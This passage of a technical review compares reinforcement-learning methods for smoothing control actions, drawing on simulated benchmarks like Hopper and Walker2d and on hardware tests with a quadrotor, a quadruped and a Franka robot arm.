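On Hopper, every regulariser raised the return in Lee and colleagues' runs and lowered it in Ko and colleagues'. Policies smoothed with Grad-CAPS or PAVE scored almost the same in both studies, but the ordinary TD3 baseline averaged 3056 (spread 888) in Lee and colleagues' runs and 3604 (spread 150) in Ko and colleagues'.

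One bad run out of five could produce a difference like this. Lee and colleagues' published mean and spread for ordinary TD3 would fit four runs scoring about 3450 and a fifth scoring about 1470. Ko and colleagues' figures for CAPS would fit four runs near 3390 and one near 1090. The summary figures in the two papers are not enough to confirm this, but the possibility is a reason not to read much into a gain or loss of a few hundred points on Hopper.

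SAC gives a steadier result. With PAVE, its Hopper return was 3489 ± 38 at an Sm of 0.56, compared with 3481 ± 98 at 0.77 without smoothing. These returns are close to the best that TD3 achieved in either study, so a high Hopper return doesn't require control nearly as rough as TD3's. On Walker2d, PAVE reduced SAC's Sm from 0.75 to 0.58, and the return rose from 4907 to 4954.

A better critic may explain why TD3's return on Walker2d rose to 5563, with smoother actions as a side effect in some runs. The rise looks like the best evidence that smoother actions improve a gait, but Ko and colleagues' PAVE policies also gained 400 points on Walker2d, and their Sm did not fall.

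### Where stronger smoothing lowers the return

Ko and colleagues' own method, DAMPER, tries to smooth a policy without working against its return. At each training step it computes two gradients. One, g_R, comes from the algorithm's usual policy loss, and the other, g_T, comes from a loss on the squared difference between successive actions. If they conflict, DAMPER removes the part of g_T that opposes g_R:

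g̃_T = g_T − (g_R·g_T / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

For example, if g_R is (1, 0) and g_T is (−1, 2), only (0, 2) remains of g_T. DAMPER then scales this relative to the length of g_R, so that the smoothing is neither negligible nor dominant.

With TD3, DAMPER reduced Sm (lower is smoother) from 3.06 to 0.24 on Hopper and from 1.94 to 0.35 on Walker2d, far more than any other method in the comparison, but returns on both tasks fell below those of ordinary TD3. SAC was already smoother. On Hopper, DAMPER lowered SAC's Sm only from 0.71 to 0.57 and had the highest return of all the methods.

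DAMPER's guarantee covers only a single small update against a fixed critic, so the loss of return with TD3 does not contradict it. Ko and colleagues point out that g_R comes from the critic's estimate, not from measured returns. Over thousands of updates, the smoother policy also visits different states and so ends up with a different critic.

These results are the strongest sign of a trade-off between smoothness and return on the two tasks, since other methods removed half or more of TD3's roughness on Hopper without a consistent loss. A legged body may need some fast corrections around ground contact, and very strong smoothing would remove them along with the jitter. PPO kept its return on Hopper at the same Sm of 0.24, but that return was only about 2900 to begin with, and a policy that hops less well may need fewer corrections.

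Removing the smoothness rewards from Athena-WBC, a whole-body controller that tracks reference motions, improved tracking success but raised the high-frequency action ratio to 0.063, seven times the reference policy's 0.009. Tracking may need faster commands than steady walking does. The smoothness rewards could also have been too strong, or have hindered learning, as they did for PPO on LunarLander.

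### How much tuning explains

Tuning explains the loss of return on LunarLander and the pendulum well, because other training setups removed a similar share of the roughness without that loss. It probably also explains much of the variation on Walker2d, where two PPO regularisers reached the same smoothness with very different returns. On Hopper, the choice of seeds seems to matter at least as much as tuning.

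It explains less about Quadruped Run and TD3 with the strongest smoothing. Nobody has shown that a quadruped can run as fast under the penalties that Seyde and colleagues used, or that TD3 can keep its full return on Walker2d at an Sm of 0.35. GQN's results on other Control Suite tasks suggest that a better schedule might help the quadruped, but a fast gait may need high torque.

Most of these studies compare each method at only one setting, so a drop in return caused by poor tuning can look like a flaw in the regulariser itself. Ko and colleagues add that methods with several losses are harder to balance and do not necessarily achieve a better trade-off than a single well-tuned loss. A fairer test would vary the strength of each regulariser from zero upwards, with many seeds, and plot return against both the size of the actions and their rate of change. Return should stay level while the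 penalty removes unnecessary jitter, and start to fall once it removes commands that the gait depends on.

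## Tests under disturbance and on physical robots

The smoothing experiments mostly compared returns in simulators, where sensors are usually exact and motors deliver the commanded torque immediately. Rough control could seem harmless in these simulators but fail on a robot with noisy sensors and slow motors. Seyde and colleagues tested for part of this problem in simulation and found no disadvantage for bang-bang policies. Results from physical robots are less favourable, although they mostly concern jitter rather than large actions.

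### Simulated disturbances

A bang-bang controller may overshoot if its commands take effect late. In the earlier example of a 1 kg mass that must move one metre, the ideal controller pushes for one second and then brakes. If every switch comes 0.05 s late, the mass reaches 1.05 m/s before it starts to brake, and stops about 10 cm past the target. The controller sends it back but switches late again, and the mass ends up oscillating indefinitely about 1.5 cm either side of the target. A controller that reduces its force near the target can bring the mass to rest despite the same delay.

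Seyde and colleagues took trained policies for Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped and ran them under five disturbances that they had not met in training.

| Disturbance | Setting |
|---|---|
| Lower control frequency | 10% of normal for Cartpole, 20% for Walker, 25% for Quadruped |
| Stuck sensor | 5% chance per step that a reading freezes for 5 steps |
| Dropped sensor | 5% chance per step that a reading becomes zero for 5 steps |
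| Sensor delay | every reading arrives 6 steps late |
| Sensor noise | random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 |

These disturbances are substantial. At 40 to 100 Hz, six steps last 60 to 150 milliseconds, and in the stuck-sensor setting each reading is out of date about a fifth of the time. Yet the Bernoulli and Gaussian policies kept similar shares of their normal scores. The two kinds also performed comparably when Seyde and colleagues trained new policies on versions of the tasks with different masses, body shapes, friction or damping.

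Seyde and colleagues' explanation is that the body acts as a low-pass filter, but this smoothing weakens quickly as commands last longer. At a fifth of the normal control frequency, a force that reverses at every step moves a mass 25 times as far. If smoothing were all that protected the Bernoulli policies, they should have fallen behind at low control frequencies, but Seyde and colleagues report no such gap.

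A simpler explanation is that the Gaussian policies were often bang-bang too, especially on Walker and Quadruped. In that case, the test compared two rough controllers and could not show how a smooth one would have done. Seyde and colleagues' Gaussian policies trained with action penalties give better evidence about smooth control. They acted more gently but were only slightly more robust to the same simulated disturbances. However, none of the five disturbances changed the motors, which still delivered every command in full.

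### What simulated motors leave out

A real motor needs time to change its torque. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) used a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm, and limited the torque at each joint to a change of 990 newton-metres (Nm) per second. At that rate, a joint would need 0.1 s to go from 50 Nm to -50 Nm, which is two control steps on HalfCheetah. If a policy reversed its command every 0.05 s, the torque would follow a triangular wave that peaks at about 25 Nm in each direction, half the intended size. The policy would in effect be controlling a body that responds differently from the one it trained on.

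Bronars and colleagues tolerated a 20% violation rate for this limit in simulation when they tuned the training setup. They reasoned that the robot would enforce the limit anyway. They also considered occasional violations acceptable if the policy did not rely on frequent, fast torque switching, though a bang-bang policy easily could.

Real joints are also flexible. The motor first twists the transmission, and the stored energy can return as vibration. Bronars and colleagues mention joint flexibility, transmission dynamics and stiction as effects that are hard to capture with idealised simulated actuators. Stiction is the friction that holds a joint still until the torque is large enough to move it. It may completely absorb very small alternations in torque, so not every difference between simulation and reality makes jitter worse.

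Large actions heat an electric motor disproportionately. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and resistive heat grows with the square of the current, so full torque heats the motor about four times as fast as half torque. Constant full torque and full torque that reverses at every step would produce the same resistive heat if the motor could follow both. Reversals also contribute to wear in a real gearbox, because each one moves the load from one side of the gear teeth to the other.

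A slow motor may not remove jitter as simply as the body does. Mysore and colleagues took a trained policy for their one-dimensional task and filtered its commands before they took effect. A median filter and a moving average caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and a finite impulse response filter caused a complete loss of control. The policy had learned how the task responded without a filter and overcompensated when the response changed. A real motor could cause the same problem, because a policy trains with the smoothing effect of its simulated body but first encounters the motor's lag at deployment.

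### Electric current on a quadrotor

The clearest measurement of the effects of rough control on a physical robot comes from Mysore and colleagues, who flew a quadrotor whose controller had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. They compared PPO policies trained with CAPS, their smoothness regulariser, against the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier neural-network flight controller, and against a conventional PID controller. A PID controller computes its commands from the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change.

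| Controller, in flight | Current (A) | Sm × 1000 | Tracking error (degrees/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 4.3 | 5.19 |
| PID | 8.07 | 0.4 | 5.01 |
| PPO with CAPS | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 9.28 ± 2.31 |
| PPO, temporal loss only | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 | 7.82 ± 2.42 |
| PPO, spatial loss only | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 14.85 ± 6.85 |

The average current was 79% lower with CAPS than with Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues describe this as an almost 80% reduction in power consumption, which follows if the battery voltage was about the same.

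The two controllers differed in more than the regulariser, as Neuroflight used a heavily engineered reward and CAPS a much simpler one. The CAPS policies also had nearly twice the tracking error, so some of the saving in current may come from less precise flying. But the PID controller tracked about as accurately as Neuroflight with only 35% of the current, so most of Neuroflight's current was unnecessary for that accuracy.

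It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from removing jitter, because CAPS also made the commands smaller and the current measurements combine both effects. In simulation, PPO with CAPS tracked about as well as PPO without it but used less than 20% of the peak motor output. With the temporal loss alone, PPO drew slightly less current than the PID controller even though its Sm was almost three times as high.

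The policies were also rougher in flight than in simulation. In the table's units, Sm rose from 3.23 to 4.3 for Neuroflight and from 0.021 to 0.16 for the CAPS policies. The CAPS increase was nearly eightfold, though from a very low level.

### Four-legged robots

On a walking robot, a policy with a much better simulated score can be nearly useless. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared SAC with a controller that ignores all sensors and moves each joint along a sine wave:

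target angle = a·sin(θ + φ) + b

Each joint has its own amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b. The phase θ advances at one speed during the leg's swing, when the sine is positive, and at another speed the rest of the time. The controller has fewer than 25 adjustable parameters, and its commands are smooth by construction.

The robot was the size of a cat, with eight joints and a spring between each motor and the part it moved. SAC and the oscillators were each trained for one million simulation steps to move forwards as fast as possible. Both sent target joint angles, and SAC sent them at 60 Hz. The simulator included the springs but not the dynamics of the motors, and Raffin and colleagues deliberately used no randomisation or extra reward terms. The table gives mean speeds over ten test episodes, with standard errors.

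| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.01 |

SAC lost 95% of its speed and the oscillators lost 35%. Raffin and colleagues found that SAC's policy sent high-frequency commands, and attribute its poor performance to the resulting jerky motion. Their explanation is plausible, but SAC also depended on sensors and the oscillators did not. In separate tests on the Gymnasium tasks, noise on a single sensor quickly reduced SAC's return, and training with such noise made the drop smaller. Unfamiliar sensor readings could therefore explain part of the failure on the robot. Running SAC with a smoothness regulariser on the same robot would help separate the two possible causes.

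The oscillators cannot replace a learned policy in general. Their mean return on HalfCheetah was 2400, compared with 10,538 for SAC, and they cannot react to a push or recover from a fall.

Christmann and colleagues had more success with learned policies on a four-legged robot. They used the same three tasks as in simulation, which were motion imitation, velocity tracking and handstands. They trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics so that a policy cannot depend on exact values. The robot's mass varied by up to 5%, the stiffness of its joint controllers by up to 10% and their damping by up to 15%. Ground friction ranged from 0.1 to 1.5, and they added noise to the actions and sensors.

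Domain randomisation alone made ordinary PPO considerably smoother on the robot. One plausible reason is that a policy that reacts strongly to tiny differences in its input disturbs its own motion when sensors are noisy, so training discourages such reactions, much as CAPS's spatial loss does.

Adding a regulariser then made less difference than in simulation. Every method was smoother than ordinary PPO in velocity tracking, but several were rougher than ordinary PPO with randomisation in motion imitation and handstands. L2C2, alone or combined with LipsNet, gave the best results overall, and task performance was similar for all methods. Christmann and colleagues measured six-second runs and reported the results only as bar charts, so small differences deserve little weight.

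Ordinary PPO policies tended to produce sudden bursts of high-frequency oscillation when someone lifted the robot or flipped it over. The policy trained with LipsNet and L2C2 stopped moving until the robot was upright on the ground again. A smoothness score from normal walking would not show this difference, because the bursts occur in states that were rare or absent in training.

### Control frequency on a robot arm

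Bronars and colleagues come closest to testing how control frequency affects jitter. Their policies sent target angles to the Franka arm, where a faster controller converted them into torques:

torque = K_p·(target − position) − K_d·velocity

Bronars and colleagues tried 49 combinations of stiffness (K_p) and damping (K_d). For each combination, they fitted the simulator to the arm's measured movements, trained PPO policies to reach targets, and ran them on the arm. They repeated this with policies trained at 10, 20, 50 and 100 Hz, while the torque controller stayed at 1000 Hz.

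A run counted as a jitter failure if any joint's velocity had a standard deviation above 0.04 radians per second during the last two seconds, when the arm should have been still. This threshold separated the runs well, as the median standard deviation was 0.001 for runs that settled and 0.675 for runs that jittered. Across all stiffness and damping settings, jitter failures fell from 21.8% of runs at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the steepest drop between 50 and 20 Hz.

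The torque controller was stable when it received smooth commands. The oscillation appeared only when the policy reacted to the arm's movements, and it was most common with high stiffness and damping. Bronars and colleagues think that a small difference between the arm and the simulator changes the policy's command, and that a stiff controller then responds with a large torque, which moves the arm further from the states the policy was trained on. With a stiffness of 500 Nm per radian, a change of 0.01 radians in the target adds 5 Nm, compared with 0.1 Nm at a stiffness of 10. At a lower control frequency, the joints have more time to settle before the policy reacts again.

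The oscillation occurred even when the simulator closely matched the arm's measured movements. Stiff, strongly damped settings matched the arm by far the best when it followed a slow sine wave, but produced the largest errors when a policy controlled it. In one reaching task, the mean error was 0.043 for these settings and 0.010 for the others. The oscillation also persisted when Bronars and colleagues varied the simulator's parameters by up to 10% during training. Christmann and colleagues' randomisation smoothed control more, perhaps partly because it included noise on the sensors and actions.

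These results show that control frequency affects jitter on a physical machine, but they don't show whether the policies would have jittered in simulation. The arm only had to reach a position and stop, whereas a legged robot has to keep reacting to the ground. At 10 Hz, it could travel some distance before its policy responded to a slip. Still, Bronars and colleagues cite work on legged robots by Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis, who found that low-frequency policies were less sensitive to motor dynamics and transferred to hardware without randomised physics.

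### Damage, wear and the missing bang-bang test

The hardware experiments measured speed, current, tracking error and oscillation, but not damage. Mysore and colleagues write that Neuroflight's oscillations could overheat the motors and that CAPS significantly reduced heating and wear, but they give no temperatures or wear measurements. Raffin and colleagues also state that SAC's commands can damage motors and increase wear. Christmann and colleagues considered the risk serious enough to keep the handstand policy trained without randomisation off their robot. That precaution was reasonable, and it also shows why such damage is rarely measured. The claims are plausible but rest on engineering judgement, and the experiments don't show how many hours of jitter a gearbox could withstand.

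No study discussed here ran a policy restricted to the two extreme actions on a physical walking robot, and the hardware studies do not report how often their policies' actions were near the bounds. On Raffin and colleagues' robot, an extreme action would be an extreme target angle, not full torque. The robot tests therefore provide good evidence against rapidly changing commands but little evidence about large ones. A policy that held full torque and reversed it only a few times per stride might be better for a real gearbox than one that made rapid, small changes in torque around zero, as long as the motors did not overheat.
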